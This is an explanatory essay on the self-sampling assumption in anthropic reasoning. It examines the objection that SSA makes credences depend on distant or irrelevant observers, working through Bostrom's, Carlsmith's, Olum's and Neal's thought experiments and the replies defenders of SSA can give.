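# The objection that the self-sampling assumption makes beliefs depend on distant observers

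## When does the self-sampling assumption make other observers matter?

The self-sampling assumption (SSA), named by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is a rule for reasoning from the fact that you are one particular observer among others. It belongs to anthropic reasoning, the part of probability and epistemology that deals with uncertainty about which observer you are, and with evidence that exists only because someone was there to gather it. In *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe* (2001), Bostrom's version has observers reason as if they were a random sample from all the observers in a set called their reference class. Bostrom has applied the rule to cosmology, thermodynamics, evolutionary biology and traffic analysis.

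Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), your confidence that a coin next door landed heads can depend on how many observers live elsewhere, even if you know you are not one of them and they will never affect you. Critics such as Ken Olum and Joe Carlsmith count this as a fault. The dependence arises only in some cases, and its size can be calculated.

A credence is a degree of belief, measured from 0 to 1. Under Bayes' rule, your credence in a hypothesis after you get some evidence is proportional to your credence before it, multiplied by the probability of that evidence if the hypothesis is true. With two hypotheses, it is often easier to work in odds. You then multiply the odds by the Bayes factor, which is the probability of the evidence on one hypothesis divided by its probability on the other. SSA is used only to set the probability that you would have your evidence if a given hypothesis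 were true, which it equates with the fraction of the reference class that would have such evidence.

The simplest illustration is a case called Dungeon, from *Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption*, the fourth chapter of Bostrom's book *Anthropic Bias* (2002). The world consists of a hundred cells, ninety blue on the outside and ten red, with one prisoner in each. You are one of the prisoners. Under SSA, your credence that your cell is blue should be 0.9. Few people disagree, and Bostrom also supports this answer with a betting argument. If all the prisoners share one credence, any value other than 0.9 lets a bookmaker arrange bets on which they are collectively certain to lose.

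### The incubator

In Dungeon the number of observers is fixed, but in Bostrom's next case, Incubator, it depends on a coin toss. A mindless machine in an otherwise empty world tosses a fair coin. On tails it makes one room with a black-bearded man inside. On heads it makes two rooms, one with a black-bearded man and the other with a white-bearded man. The rooms are dark, and everyone in them knows the set-up. You find yourself in a room. What should your credence in tails be? Then the lights come on and you see that your beard is black. What should your credence in tails be now?

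Bostrom argues that seeing you have a black beard should raise your credence in tails, so you shouldn't answer 1/2 both before and after you see it. While you are still in the dark, you know that a white beard would prove heads. If one of the two colours you might see would raise your credence in heads, the other must lower it for your credences to be consistent. The coin's fairness doesn't justify staying at 1/2, because a known chance fixes your credence only as long as you have no other relevant information, and your beard colour is relevant.

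That argument requires your credence to change between the dark stage and the lit one. It doesn't settle what your credence should be in the dark stage, and SSA and its main rival differ on this.

On SSA, your credence in tails starts at 1/2. Whichever way the coin fell, everyone in the reference class is a man in a dark room, so being one yourself is no evidence either way. When the lights come on, you see that your beard is black, which has probability 1 on tails and 1/2 on heads. That gives a Bayes factor of 2 in favour of tails and raises your credence in tails to 2/3.

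Under the rival self-indication assumption (SIA), your existence favours hypotheses with more observers who, for all you know, might be you. In the dark, there are two such observers if the coin lands heads and one if it lands tails, so your credence in tails starts at 1/3. Seeing your black beard then doubles the odds on tails, as it does under the self-sampling assumption, and raises your credence to 1/2. The two assumptions differ in whether your existence is already evidence before you see the beard.

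A candidate is a member of the reference class who, for all you know, is you. An outsider is a member you know you are not. In the dark, both of the men made on heads are candidates. Once you have seen your black beard, the white-bearded man is an outsider. SIA uses only the number of candidates, while SSA uses their share of the whole reference class, which includes outsiders.

### A man or a rock in Room 2

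Bostrom recognized this consequence and illustrated it with a variant in which a black-bearded man appears in Room 1 however the coin lands, and something else appears in Room 2 only if it lands heads. You learn that you are the man in Room 1. Under SSA, your credence in heads should be 1/3 if the other thing is a white-bearded man, but 1/2 if it is a rock. SSA therefore makes what you should believe about the coin depend on what would be in Room 2, even though you know you are in Room 1.

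With a second man in the reference class, a random draw has a 1/2 chance of picking the man in Room 1 on heads, but is certain to pick him on tails. A rock cannot be drawn, so its presence doesn't make it less probable that you are in Room 1. SIA gives 1/2 in both versions, because there is one candidate on heads and one on tails, whatever is in Room 2.

Bostrom wanted to find where the reference class has to stop, and the dependence on other observers did not undermine the chapter's argument. A rock falls outside the class because it cannot bet or be wrong, and because it is hard to imagine being unsure whether you are the man in one room or the rock in the other. Armchairs, planets, plants and bacteria are excluded for similar reasons. Bostrom left harder cases, such as a gifted chimpanzee or a Neanderthal, unsettled at this stage. These cases matter in the variant with two rooms, because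 if a chimpanzee is in Room 2, your credence in heads is 1/3 or 1/2 depending on whether the reference class includes chimpanzees.

In some cases, though, no such decision is needed. Suppose polar bears replace the prisoners in ten of the blue cells in Dungeon. You know you are not a bear, so you could be in any of the other ninety cells, eighty of which are blue. Your credence in blue therefore falls from 0.9 to 80/90, or about 0.889. As Bostrom points out, the answer is the same whether or not bears belong to the reference class. The same is true if the ten occupants are people with a birthmark that you lack. These people are outsiders in the full sense, creatures just like you whom you know you are not.

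### The general rule

A formula shows what separates the bears from the man in Room 2. Suppose there are several hypotheses, H₁, H₂ and so on, and write P(Hᵢ) for your credence in hypothesis Hᵢ before you take account of who you are. If Hᵢ is true, the reference class contains:

- nᵢ candidates;
- mᵢ local outsiders, whose number may vary from one hypothesis to another;
- K background outsiders, who exist whichever hypothesis is true.

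Assume that all these numbers are finite and that nothing in your evidence marks you out as one candidate rather than another. A random draw from the reference class then lands on a candidate with probability nᵢ/(nᵢ + mᵢ + K). Putting this into Bayes' rule gives the verdict of SSA:

P(Hᵢ | evidence) is proportional to P(Hᵢ) × nᵢ/(nᵢ + mᵢ + K).

To turn these quantities into credences, divide each by their sum.

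For SIA, Bostrom's procedure is to begin one step earlier and multiply each P(Hᵢ) by the size of the whole reference class on that hypothesis, and only then to apply SSA. The size appears once above the line and once below it, and cancels:

P(Hᵢ | evidence) is proportional to P(Hᵢ) × nᵢ.

Carlsmith (2021), in *Learning from the fact that you exist*, states the two rules in much the same form. If r is the size of the reference class, SSA scales the prior credence by n/r and SIA scales it by n. The first formula above splits r into its parts. Carlsmith prefers to state SIA without a reference class, since r doesn't affect its results.

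For two hypotheses, the Bayes factor that SSA gives in favour of H₁ over H₂ is

(n₁/n₂) × (n₂ + m₂ + K)/(n₁ + m₁ + K).

The first term, n₁/n₂, is the Bayes factor under SIA. The second is a correction that compares the size of the reference class on the two hypotheses, and outsiders affect the SSA Bayes factor only through this term.

If n + m is the same on both hypotheses, the correction is 1 and K drops out. This happens in Dungeon, where the two hypotheses, that you are in a blue cell and that you are in a red one, concern your place within a single world, so the reference class has the same size on both. If K further observers live outside the dungeon, SSA assigns the hypotheses weights of 80/(100 + K) and 10/(100 + K) when the reference class includes the bears, and 80/(90 + K) and 10/(90 + K) when it excludes them. The odds are eight to one in both cases, whatever the value of K.

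The same thing can happen when the hypotheses describe different worlds. In one of Carlsmith's cases, God tosses a fair coin and makes ten people either way. On heads, one person gets a red jacket and the other nine get blue; on tails, all ten get red. You see that your jacket is red. Under SSA you compare the share of people with red jackets, which is 1/10 on heads and 10/10 on tails. Under SIA you compare the number of people you could be, which is one on heads and ten on tails. Both methods give a credence of 1/11 in heads, and the credence would stay the same if there were also a trillion observers on distant planets whichever way the coin landed.

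If the nine people in blue jackets are replaced with nine chimpanzees in a jungle, heads makes one human and nine chimpanzees, and tails makes ten humans. SIA still gives heads a probability of 1/11. SSA also gives 1/11 if chimpanzees belong to the reference class. If they don't, SSA gives 1/2, because you are then certain to be a human in a room either way. Without the chimpanzees, the reference class is ten times larger on tails than on heads, so the correction is no longer 1.

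Whenever the sizes differ in this way, K matters too. Let D be the amount by which the local population, n + m, is larger on H₂ than on H₁. The correction equals 1 + D/(n₁ + m₁ + K). As K becomes large compared with D, the correction approaches 1 and SSA's answer approaches SIA's.

### Two coin tosses

A pair of examples in Carlsmith's style shows how fast this happens. In the first, heads makes one person in a white room and tails makes two, each in a white room of their own. You wake in a white room. There are no local outsiders, so SSA weighs 1/(1 + K) for heads against 2/(2 + K) for tails, and

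P(heads) = (K + 2)/(3K + 4).

With no other observers, this probability is 1/2. One outsider lowers it to 3/7 (about 0.429), more than two-fifths of the way to SIA's answer of 1/3. Ten outsiders lower it to about 0.353.

In the second example the extra people are outsiders. Heads makes one person, who wears a red jacket. Tails makes one person in a red jacket and a million in blue. Your jacket is red, so there is one candidate on each hypothesis, and

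P(heads) = (K + 1,000,001)/(2K + 1,000,002).

The self-indication assumption (SIA) gives heads a probability of 1/2. If there are no observers outside the experiment, the self-sampling assumption (SSA) makes you almost certain of heads, because on tails a randomly chosen observer would nearly always be someone in blue.

| Background outsiders (K) | White rooms: P(heads) | Red jacket: P(heads) |
|---|---|---|
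| 0 | 0.5 | 0.999999 |
| 10 | 0.353 | 0.999989 |
| 1,000 | 0.3336 | 0.999001 |
| 1 million | 0.3333 | 0.667 |
| 1 billion | 0.3333 | 0.50025 |
| SIA, any K | 0.3333 | 0.5 |

In the white rooms, where D is 1, adding a village of strangers makes the two rules give nearly the same answer. In the red-jacket case, where D is a million, adding a thousand strangers scarcely changes the answer. Adding a million brings it to about two-thirds, and it takes about 250 million to come within 0.001 of SIA's answer.

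Bostrom described the effect in *Investigations into the Doomsday Argument* (1996), years before *Anthropic Bias*. He was replying to John Leslie, who defends the argument that our early place in human history makes early extinction more likely than we thought. Leslie had held that if God tosses a coin once and makes ten people on heads or one on tails, the people made should put the odds at fifty-fifty, but that after many such tosses each of them should favour heads as the source of their own existence. Bostrom replied that the number of tosses did not matter. Suppose a thousand humans already exist, a single toss adds ten more on heads or one more on tails, and you learn that you are one of those added. The people added make up about 1 per cent of humanity on heads and about 0.1 per cent on tails, so the odds on heads are close to ten to one (9.9 to one by the formula). Without the original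 thousand, the odds are even. Bostrom added that any such experiment on Earth would have about six billion people in the background.

These texts use the word "outsider" in two senses. In the 1996 paper it means a person who exists independently of the coin, and Bostrom extends it to extraterrestrial civilisations in *The Doomsday Argument is Alive and Kicking*. Carlsmith uses it for people you know you are not, which is the sense adopted here. Bostrom's thousand humans are outsiders only in the first sense. Before you learn that the toss produced you, they are all candidates, since you might be any of them. The million people in blue jackets are outsiders in Carlsmith's sense, although their existence depends entirely on the coin. A background outsider is an outsider in both senses, someone you know you are not and who exists however the coin falls.

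The agreement between SSA and SIA depends on the second half of that description. Suppose that in the white-room case a billion distant observers exist if the coin fell heads and two billion if it fell tails. SSA now compares 1/(1 billion + 1) for heads with 2/(2 billion + 2) for tails. These are equal, so your credence in heads is 1/2, as it was when nobody else existed. SIA still gives 1/3.

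## Why is this dependence thought to be a fault?

Critics of the self-sampling assumption (SSA) accept this arithmetic but object to what it implies. They make three complaints, which are easy to confuse. The first is that the other observers are irrelevant, because they can neither affect the coin nor tell you how it landed. The second is that the answer is arbitrary, because it depends on who counts as an observer. The third is that the answer is unstable, because changes that seem trivial can alter it a great deal. A defender of SSA could rebut one of these complaints and still face the others.

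### Observers who cannot affect the coin

The emphasis on distance comes from *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* (Olum 2000). Bostrom had accepted that the doomsday argument loses its force if the universe holds many alien civilisations, some short-lived and some long-lived. Most observers would then live in the long-lived ones, so you should expect to be in one. Olum replies that our estimate of humanity's prospects would then depend on aliens in regions that can never exchange a signal with ours. Olum finds this very strange, because conditions in such places "should not affect our future".

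That wording makes SSA sound worse than it is. Under SSA the aliens don't affect our future, only how confident we should be about it. One thing can be evidence about another without affecting it, as a falling barometer is evidence of a coming storm. But the barometer is a good guide because both its reading and the storm depend on air pressure. Background outsiders have no such link with the coin, so their number, taken by itself, is no evidence about it.

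The distant observers change the weight of another piece of evidence. Suppose someone puts one white ball in an urn if a coin lands heads and two if it lands tails, and you draw a ball without looking. If the urn holds nothing else, you learn nothing about the coin from drawing white. If it also holds a thousand black balls, you are almost twice as likely to draw white on tails as on heads. You would therefore be wrong to ignore the black balls, even though they have no influence on the coin.

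Somebody drew a ball from the urn, but the physicists Hartle and Srednicki deny in *Are We Typical?* (2007) that anything comparable has happened to us. They imagine two theories about life in the solar system. Theory A predicts intelligent beings in Jupiter's atmosphere, far more numerous than humans because Jupiter is so much larger than Earth, while Theory B predicts none. Hartle and Srednicki think it absurd to reject A merely because it would make humans untypical.

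*Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad* (2017) gives a numerical example. If Jovian life has a prior probability of 0.5 and would by now have produced a trillion individuals, reasoning from typicality lowers its probability to less than 1 per cent, although nobody has gone to look. With the 6.57 billion humans of Hartle and Srednicki's paper, the figure is about 0.65 per cent. This reasoning is SSA with Jovians in the reference class. The number of Jovians depends on which theory is true, but they are not cut off from us as Olum's aliens are, so a probe could settle whether they exist. The objection is that SSA makes you nearly certain they don't exist before anyone has sent one.

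The problem is worse when there is already direct evidence about the distant observers. In a case from *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed*, archaeologists report strong evidence that quadrillions of prehistoric people much like us once lived. A philosopher tells them that their data must be wrong, because if it were right, we would be unlikely to live so late. If one quadrillion such people would join a reference class of 110 billion other humans, SSA gives a Bayes factor of about 9,000 against their existence, which the evidence from the excavations would have to outweigh.

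Hartle and Srednicki say the mistake is to multiply the probability of our data by H/(H + J), as reasoning from typicality does when there are H humans and J Jovians. They say this factor would be correct if someone had picked one intelligent being at random from the whole solar system and told us the result. They call it the selection fallacy to calculate as if this had happened when it has not. They add that it would certainly be wrong to square the factor, even though both of them are human.

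This last point does SSA little harm. If a random draw picks Hartle, it is no further surprise that Srednicki is also human, so the factor should be counted only once. The lack of a real draw doesn't settle the question either. Nobody drew the prisoners in Dungeon at random, yet SSA's answer there is hardly disputed. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, point out that in the Monty Hall problem, where a prize lies behind one of three doors, you can give each door a probability of 1/3 without believing that a random mechanism placed the prize.

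The irrelevance complaint is strongest in the case of the Jovians, because we know that we aren't Jovians. Equal probabilities can express ignorance, and the prisoner doesn't know which cell he is in. Even in Incubator, there was a dark stage when you might have been the white-bearded man. But no human has ever had to wonder whether they were a Jovian, so SSA has to spread probability over beings who were never real possibilities for you.

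But Hartle and Srednicki's own rule has a serious drawback. They ask only how probable it is, under a given theory, that someone somewhere has exactly our data. Their paper describes a universe that passes through many cycles, each of them red or blue. On one theory every cycle is red, and on the other only some are. If observers are almost certain to arise in every cycle, both theories make it almost certain that someone sees red. Seeing red yourself then can't help you choose between them, even if the second theory allows just one red cycle in a hundred.

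According to *Boltzmann babies in the proper time measure* (2007), such a rule would end experimental science, and building a second laboratory would make the results of both less conclusive. *Typicality Defended* (2007) accepts that a theory isn't wrong merely because it makes us untypical, but argues that the probabilities a theory gives to all the possible data should add up to one. With one red cycle and ninety-nine blue, the rule gives red and blue each a probability close to 1, so the total is close to 2.

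These criticisms don't show that outsiders have to count. The self-indication assumption (SIA) ignores outsiders too, yet in this universe it favours the all-red theory by a hundred to one, because you could be any of a hundred people if that theory is true and only one if its rival is. In the Jupiter case, *Prediction and explanation in the multiverse* (2007) points out that under SIA being human is no evidence either way. You can therefore learn from experiments without counting people you know you are not, if you are willing to favour populous worlds.

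### Which creatures count

Olum also gives a case in which distance plays no part. Suppose God makes two sets of rooms. One has ten rooms with a human in each. The other has a thousand, with humans in the first ten and chimpanzees in the rest. You are a human in a room numbered 1 to 10. You are equally likely to be in either set, however clever chimpanzees are.

Now suppose God tosses a fair coin instead, and makes only the ten humans on heads, or ten humans and 990 chimpanzees on tails. Olum thinks your credence in heads should be 1/2. SSA gives 1/2 if chimpanzees are outside the reference class. If they are inside it, humans make up the whole class on heads and a hundredth of it on tails, so your credence in heads rises to 100/101, or about 0.99. You therefore need to know something about chimpanzees' minds to set your credence in heads, even though you know you aren't a chimpanzee. Olum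 blames this on treating possible observers differently from actual ones, since chimpanzees' minds make no difference to your credence when God makes both sets of rooms.

Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, objects that the choice of a reference class isn't a question of fact. Bostrom compares it to the choice of a prior probability, but Neal replies that a prior reflects beliefs about the world, while a choice of reference class reflects an ethical judgement, if it reflects anything. Neal argues that such a judgement shouldn't alter our beliefs about matters of fact. In Neal's example, a forecast of whether humanity will colonise the galaxy would depend on the latest research into whether apes can learn language, as well as on research into interstellar travel.

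The ape research is not quite the right example, because it does uncover facts. A better one is two people who agree about the coin and about everything chimpanzees can do, but disagree about whether such creatures belong in the reference class. One gives heads a probability of 0.99 and the other gives it 0.5, and no further discovery about chimpanzees would settle which class they should use.

In the newest answer to this complaint, Brewer and colleagues argue that the choice of reference class doesn't change substantive conclusions, provided the class is large enough for the question. In their example, Alice knows that she was born in Wales and wonders how the populations of Wales and the United States compare. Her birthplace supports theories on which Wales has a large share of her reference class, whether that class is the people of those two countries or the people of the United Kingdom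 and North America. In the second case, Wales's share equals the United Kingdom's share of the class multiplied by Wales's share of the United Kingdom. They conclude that the two calculations describe the same evidence in different terms.

Brewer and colleagues give the argument informally and leave a fuller theory to later work. As it stands, the argument doesn't remove the problem in Olum's case, where the set-up fixes the whole population on heads and on tails, and the two classes still give probabilities of 0.99 and 0.5. Perhaps a class is large enough only if it includes everything whose number is in question. It would then include the chimpanzees, and it seems it would also include 990 rocks, because Brewer and colleagues see no necessary connection between reference classes and consciousness. That would end the arbitrariness, but only by accepting the answer that Olum rejects.

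### The killed and the never created

The outsiders in Carlsmith's examples are chimpanzees in a nearby jungle, people who have just died, and bystanders watching an experiment, so the examples have little to do with distance. The essay containing them became, with few changes, the first chapter of Carlsmith's thesis, *A Stranger Priority?*. The essay's best evidence of instability is a pair of cases condensed from an argument by Stuart Armstrong.

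In the killing case, God tosses a fair coin and, however it lands, makes ten people in the dark, one in a red jacket and nine in blue. An hour later, God kills everyone in blue if the coin landed heads, or the person in red if it landed tails, then rings a bell, which you hear. How confident should you be that your jacket is red, and so that the coin landed heads? (Carlsmith's text reverses the killings, but a survivor in red would then mean the coin landed tails.) In the non-creation case, God kills nobody, but makes one person in red if the coin lands heads or nine people in blue if it lands tails, and you wake in the dark.

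SIA gives heads a probability of 10 per cent in both cases, because there is one person you could be on heads and nine on tails. SSA gives heads 10 per cent in the killing case and 50 per cent in the other. In the killing case, the dead still belong to the reference class, so it has ten members however the coin fell, and the survivors make up one-tenth of it on heads and nine-tenths on tails. In the other case, there are no dead to include, so you could be anyone in the class on either result, as in the dark stage of Incubator. Under SSA, your credence in heads therefore depends on whether some people you know you are not spent an hour in the dark before they died.

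Now add K background outsiders to both cases. The killing case stays at 10 per cent, because the reference class is still the same size either way. In the non-creation case SSA compares 1/(1 + K) for heads with 9/(9 + K) for tails, so

P(heads) = (9 + K)/(18 + 10K).

One stranger lowers this probability from 0.5 to 0.357, ten lower it to 0.161, and a hundred to 0.107. In a populated world, the two cases therefore give nearly the same probability. This only partly helps defenders of SSA, because the strangers who close the gap are the sort of people who are irrelevant according to the first complaint.

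Another oddity is that SSA's answer jumps when the hour is shortened to nothing. If the victims have even a second of experience, they count as observers and SSA gives 10 per cent. If God acts before they wake, it gives 50 per cent. Bostrom's strong self-sampling assumption (SSSA) removes this jump by applying the rule to observer-moments (brief stretches of one observer's experience) instead of whole observers. Suppose everyone waits in the dark for a time t and the survivors live on for a time T. The moments before the bell then count as background outsiders, and the formula above applies with K = 10t/T. But your credence then depends on how long the survivors will live. After an hour's wait, it is about 16 per cent if they have one more hour and almost exactly 50 per cent if they have forty more years.

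A similar pair of cases comes from the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her only on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of that day with a drug, and wake her again on Tuesday. Philosophers dispute whether, on waking, she should give heads a probability of 1/2 or 1/3. In 2002 Cian Dorr proposed a variant, which Carlsmith retells with a bell. Beauty now wakes on both days however the coin lands, but if it landed heads, a bell rings about an hour after she wakes on Tuesday. On waking, she gives 1/4 to each combination of coin and day. When no bell rings, she rules out heads and Tuesday, and each of the other three rises to 1/3. Under SSA, with her own awakenings as the reference class, heads then has a probability of 1/3 in this variant but 1/2 in the original, where she sleeps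 through Tuesday if the coin lands heads.

Bradley (2003), in *Sleeping Beauty*, quotes Dorr's version, which has no bell and uses a weaker drug, so that Beauty's memories return after a minute. Bradley accepts 1/3 for that case but denies that this answer carries over to the original. While Beauty waits, she might find out for certain that the coin landed heads, so finding out nothing is evidence for tails. In the original, she has no chance of finding this out. This is a fair account of what she learns, and it suggests that the difference between the two cases isn't trivial. It fits the killing case less well, because people whom God kills never find out that they are dead, so the survivors haven't missed a signal they might have received.

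Neal adds a Prince to the original Sleeping Beauty experiment. He sleeps in the same room as Beauty, and the experimenters wake him on both days however the coin lands. If he wakes and finds Beauty awake, he should assign heads a probability of 1/3, since she is awake on twice as many days if the coin lands tails. If Beauty applies SSA to her own awakenings alone, she assigns heads 1/2, although she and the Prince have the same information and can discuss it. If the reference class includes both sets of awakenings, they both assign heads 2/5. If it also includes everyone else's awakenings, the answer is about 1/3. Neal finds the intermediate answer doubtful because it is so sensitive to the number of companions.

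Dorr, however, accepts a dependence of this kind. In a footnote to *A challenge for halfers*, Dorr holds that 1/3 is exactly the right credence in heads only when the expected total of conscious, rational life in the universe does not depend on how the coin lands. If Beauty knows that she is the only rational being and that tails will double her conscious life, Dorr gives heads 1/2. Getting 1/3 in that case too would require favouring populous worlds in advance, which Dorr finds implausible.

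That paper's main argument concerns a different kind of instability. Beauty can see the weather, which is in one of n equally likely states each day. If she considers only that she wakes at least once in weather like this, her credence in heads is n/(3n − 1). That is 1/2 when n is 1, 2/5 when n is 2, and close to 1/3 when n is large. Dorr thinks the weather obviously shouldn't matter in this way. The calculation has the same form as Hartle and Srednicki's rule, so a rule that ignores outsiders can be unstable too.

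### Outsiders and reference classes

Carlsmith doubts that the puzzle about outsiders adds much to a complaint made earlier in the same essay, that nobody can say what a reference class is or what fixes its boundaries.

This seems right for the arbitrariness complaint, which is about where the boundary falls. But everyone in the killing case is an ordinary human being, so there is no doubtful creature to classify. Suppose philosophers agreed on a universal reference class, containing every observer, with no borderline cases. SSA would still give 10 per cent when people die and, if nobody else existed, 50 per cent when they never exist. Its answer in the white-room case would still depend on how many strangers live elsewhere. Irrelevance and instability are therefore separate complaints, which an agreed boundary would not answer.

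Distance adds little to the objection. It doesn't appear in the formula, so a stranger in the next room changes your credence exactly as much as one whom no signal could ever reach. Placing the strangers in remote regions, as Olum does, rules out the possibility that they influence the coin or carry news of it.

The dependence disappears only if the reference class excludes every observer-moment you can tell apart from your own, as the minimal reference class does.

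## How can defenders of the assumption reply?

With the minimal reference class, the self-sampling assumption (SSA) would not make beliefs depend on distant observers. Bostrom rejects this class because, in a large enough universe, it would stop evidence from favouring one theory over another. Defenders of SSA can cite this problem as a reason to count observers outside the class. They can also look for a slightly wider class, treat the choice of class as partly a matter of judgement, or accept the dependence on distant observers and argue that rival rules have worse problems.

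### Evidence in a very large universe

The argument for outsiders begins with a problem in cosmology that Bostrom (2002) describes in *Self-Locating Belief in Big Worlds*. In a big enough universe, random fluctuations will occasionally produce a brain in any given state, including one with false memories of an experiment. Suppose one theory puts the temperature of the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe, at 2.7 kelvin, and another puts it at 3.1. Astronomers measure 2.7. If both theories describe a universe that big, then on either theory somebody somewhere almost certainly seems to measure 2.7. The fact that somebody does therefore can't help us choose between the theories, just as we couldn't use Hartle and Srednicki's rule to distinguish an all-red universe from one that is mostly blue.

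Bostrom solves this by treating our evidence as the fact that *we* measured 2.7. Nearly everyone who measures carefully gets that figure on the first theory, while only a few deluded or oddly placed observers get it on the second. Under SSA, the measurement therefore strongly favours the first theory.

Bostrom illustrates this with a case called Blackbeards and Whitebeards. God tosses a fair coin and puts three people in three rooms. On heads, two have black beards and one has a white beard; on tails, one has a black beard and two have white beards. You look in a mirror and see that your beard is black. If everyone belongs to the reference class, the probability of seeing a black beard is 2/3 on heads and 1/3 on tails, so your credence in heads rises from 1/2 to 2/3. The minimal class contains only people who see a black beard, so the probability is 1 whether the coin lands heads or tails,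 and your credence stays at 1/2. In *Observation Selection Theory*, the tenth chapter of *Anthropic Bias*, Bostrom proves more generally that under the minimal class, your evidence never changes the odds between two theories if each guarantees that at least one observer has that evidence.

This is a good argument against the minimal class, but it gives little support to the dependence on distant observers that critics complain about. God makes three people whether the coin lands heads or tails, so K cancels out and SSA gives 2/3 however many strangers live elsewhere. The self-indication assumption (SIA) also gives 2/3, without counting anyone with a white beard, because you could be either of two people on heads and only one on tails.

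Now suppose the totals differ, so that heads still makes two blackbeards and one whitebeard, but tails makes two blackbeards and four whitebeards. SSA then gives heads a probability of (6 + K)/(9 + 2K), which falls from 2/3 towards 1/2 as K grows, while SIA gives 1/2 for every K. The problem of deluded observers doesn't settle which answer is right, because it concerns theories that differ over what most observers see but need not differ over how many observers there are.

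The argument also requires fewer outsiders than it first seems to. In *Observation Selection Theory Applied*, the next chapter of the book, Bostrom points out that a class only slightly wider than the minimal one is enough. It could contain only observer-moments almost exactly like yours. If the true temperature is 2.7 kelvin, the readings in these moments cluster around yours. If it is 3.1, only people affected by random error get readings near yours, and those readings are spread fairly evenly, so a much smaller fraction of them match yours exactly. The measurement still favours 2.7, even though the class leaves out chimpanzees, Jovians and everyone else whose experience is unlike yours.

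### Changing class when the lights come on

Bostrom argues that you can narrow the reference class when you need to. He uses the strong self-sampling assumption (SSSA), which applies the rule to observer-moments. For example, a man with no lasting memory who spends two hours in Room 1 and one hour in Room 2 should always give a probability of 2/3 to being in Room 1. The length of a moment doesn't matter, provided that all moments are the same length and short enough for the problem.

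In the third version of Incubator, everyone spends an hour in the dark and then an hour with the lights on. If each hour of each person's life counts as one observer-moment, tails produces two moments and heads produces four. In either case, someone sees a black beard in exactly one moment. If all the moments belong to one class, seeing a black beard has a probability of 1/2 on tails and 1/4 on heads. Your credence in tails therefore rises to 2/3, as it did when we applied SSA to whole observers.

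But suppose your class changes when the lights come on. Moments in the dark form one class, moments of seeing a black beard form another, and moments of seeing a white beard form a third. Once you see your black beard, every moment in your class is one of seeing a black beard, however the coin landed, so your credence in tails stays at 1/2. Strangers elsewhere make no difference, because their moments are never in your class.

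This seems to contradict Bostrom's earlier argument that your credence must change when you see your beard. Bostrom replies that the earlier argument assumed that you gain information and lose none when the lights come on. But you do lose some, because you can no longer truthfully think "this is a moment in the dark", so the usual rule for updating on new information doesn't determine what you should believe once the lights are on. Bostrom claims only that changing reference class in this way is permissible.

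*Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* objects that restricting the reference class to avoid an unwelcome conclusion ignores ordinary updating. If you thought two hypotheses equally likely and then learned something that only one guaranteed, you have gained evidence for that one.

Carlsmith, following a suggestion by Bastian Stern, argues that changing the reference class fails even by Bostrom's own standards. In the red-jacket case, where tails adds a million people in blue, your credence in heads stays at 1/2 when you see red only if your class is limited to people who know they are in red. Now suppose God makes a million people either way. On heads they all wear red, and on tails one wears red and the rest wear blue. Bostrom should want you to be almost certain of heads if you see red, for the same reason that a reading of 2.7 kelvin should favour the theory on which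 most people get that reading. But the class of people who know they are in red again gives 1/2. You would need a different class in each case to get both answers Bostrom wants, although the cases differ only in how many people wear red on heads.

Bostrom's tenth chapter contains the beginnings of a defence. He suggests there that you should follow whichever rule you expect to give the right answer to the largest fraction of the observer-moments that apply it. People who already know how the coin landed may not be applying a rule of this kind, so you could leave them out of the count. You would then exclude the white-bearded man in Incubator, where a white beard proves that the coin landed heads, but include everyone in Blackbeards and Whitebeards, where a white beard doesn't prove how the coin landed. This gives the answers Bostrom wants in both cases.

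Bostrom's suggestion doesn't work for Carlsmith's million people. Anyone in a blue jacket there can be certain of tails, so everyone in blue is excluded from the reference class and your credence in heads is 1/2. But if just one of the million people created if the coin lands heads wore blue, nobody in blue could be certain of tails. They would all be included again, and your credence in heads would jump to 0.999999. Bostrom offers the suggestion only as an idea worth exploring, and admits that it is hard to say when two people are applying the same rule.

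### Is a reference class like a prior?

Bostrom suspects that the choice of reference class will always be partly subjective. The class has to be wider than the minimal one, and if you reject SSA's strangest results, it also has to be narrower than the universal one. Arbitrary differences between observer-moments shouldn't put them in separate classes. Within these limits, he thinks reasonable people may choose different classes, just as many Bayesians think reasonable people may have different prior probabilities.

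Carlsmith agrees that comparing reference classes to priors helps. People with different priors often come to agree when the evidence is strong, and some conclusions hold for almost any reference class. Bostrom uses this robustness as a test of scientific rigour, since the scientific uses of SSA work with a wide range of classes, while the paradoxical ones need a rather special set. This answers part of the arbitrariness complaint, because you needn't decide whether chimpanzees belong in the reference class to trust a measurement that puts the cosmic background radiation at 2.7 kelvin.

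The comparison is weaker in the cases that critics use. The two people who give heads 0.99 and 0.5 do so because they disagree about whether chimpanzees belong in the reference class. A reliable witness could bring them to agree about that toss, but they would disagree just as much about another world set up in the same way. Evidence changes your prior, but the witness's report gives neither of them a reason to change reference class.

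Neal argues that people who share all their information should be able to agree, and this limits which reference classes they can use. Suppose theory A predicts ten pairs of people, each with one person in red and one in blue. Theory B predicts the same ten pairs plus ten people in blue without partners. The theories start out equally likely, and you are in red and have a partner.

If your class contains only people in red, you were certain to have a partner on either theory, so you give A a probability of 1/2. Your partner's class contains only people in blue, half of whom have no partner if B is true, so your partner gives A 2/3. You disagree even after sharing everything you know. If you each use a class containing people of both colours, you both give A 3/5.

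Neal observes that this makes SSA less arbitrary but harder to use, because you have to know everyone with whom you should expect to agree. It also makes the answer depend on strangers again. If K of them belong to the shared class, the answer becomes (30 + K)/(50 + 2K), which approaches 1/2 as K grows. Under SIA, you and your partner both answer 1/2 even without the strangers, and even if you use different classes.

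### The presumptuous philosopher

Defenders of SSA can also accept the dependence and argue that giving up SSA would have worse consequences. The usual alternative is SIA, and Bostrom's main objection to it is the presumptuous philosopher thought experiment, which Bostrom and Ćirković use against Olum in *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption* (2003). In it, physicists have narrowed the candidates for a final theory to two, which they consider about equally plausible. One predicts a trillion trillion observers and the other a trillion trillion trillion. The physicists are about to run a simple experiment to decide between the theories when a philosopher who accepts SIA tells them not to bother, because the second is already about a trillion times more likely. Bostrom and Ćirković regard this as close to a refutation of SIA.

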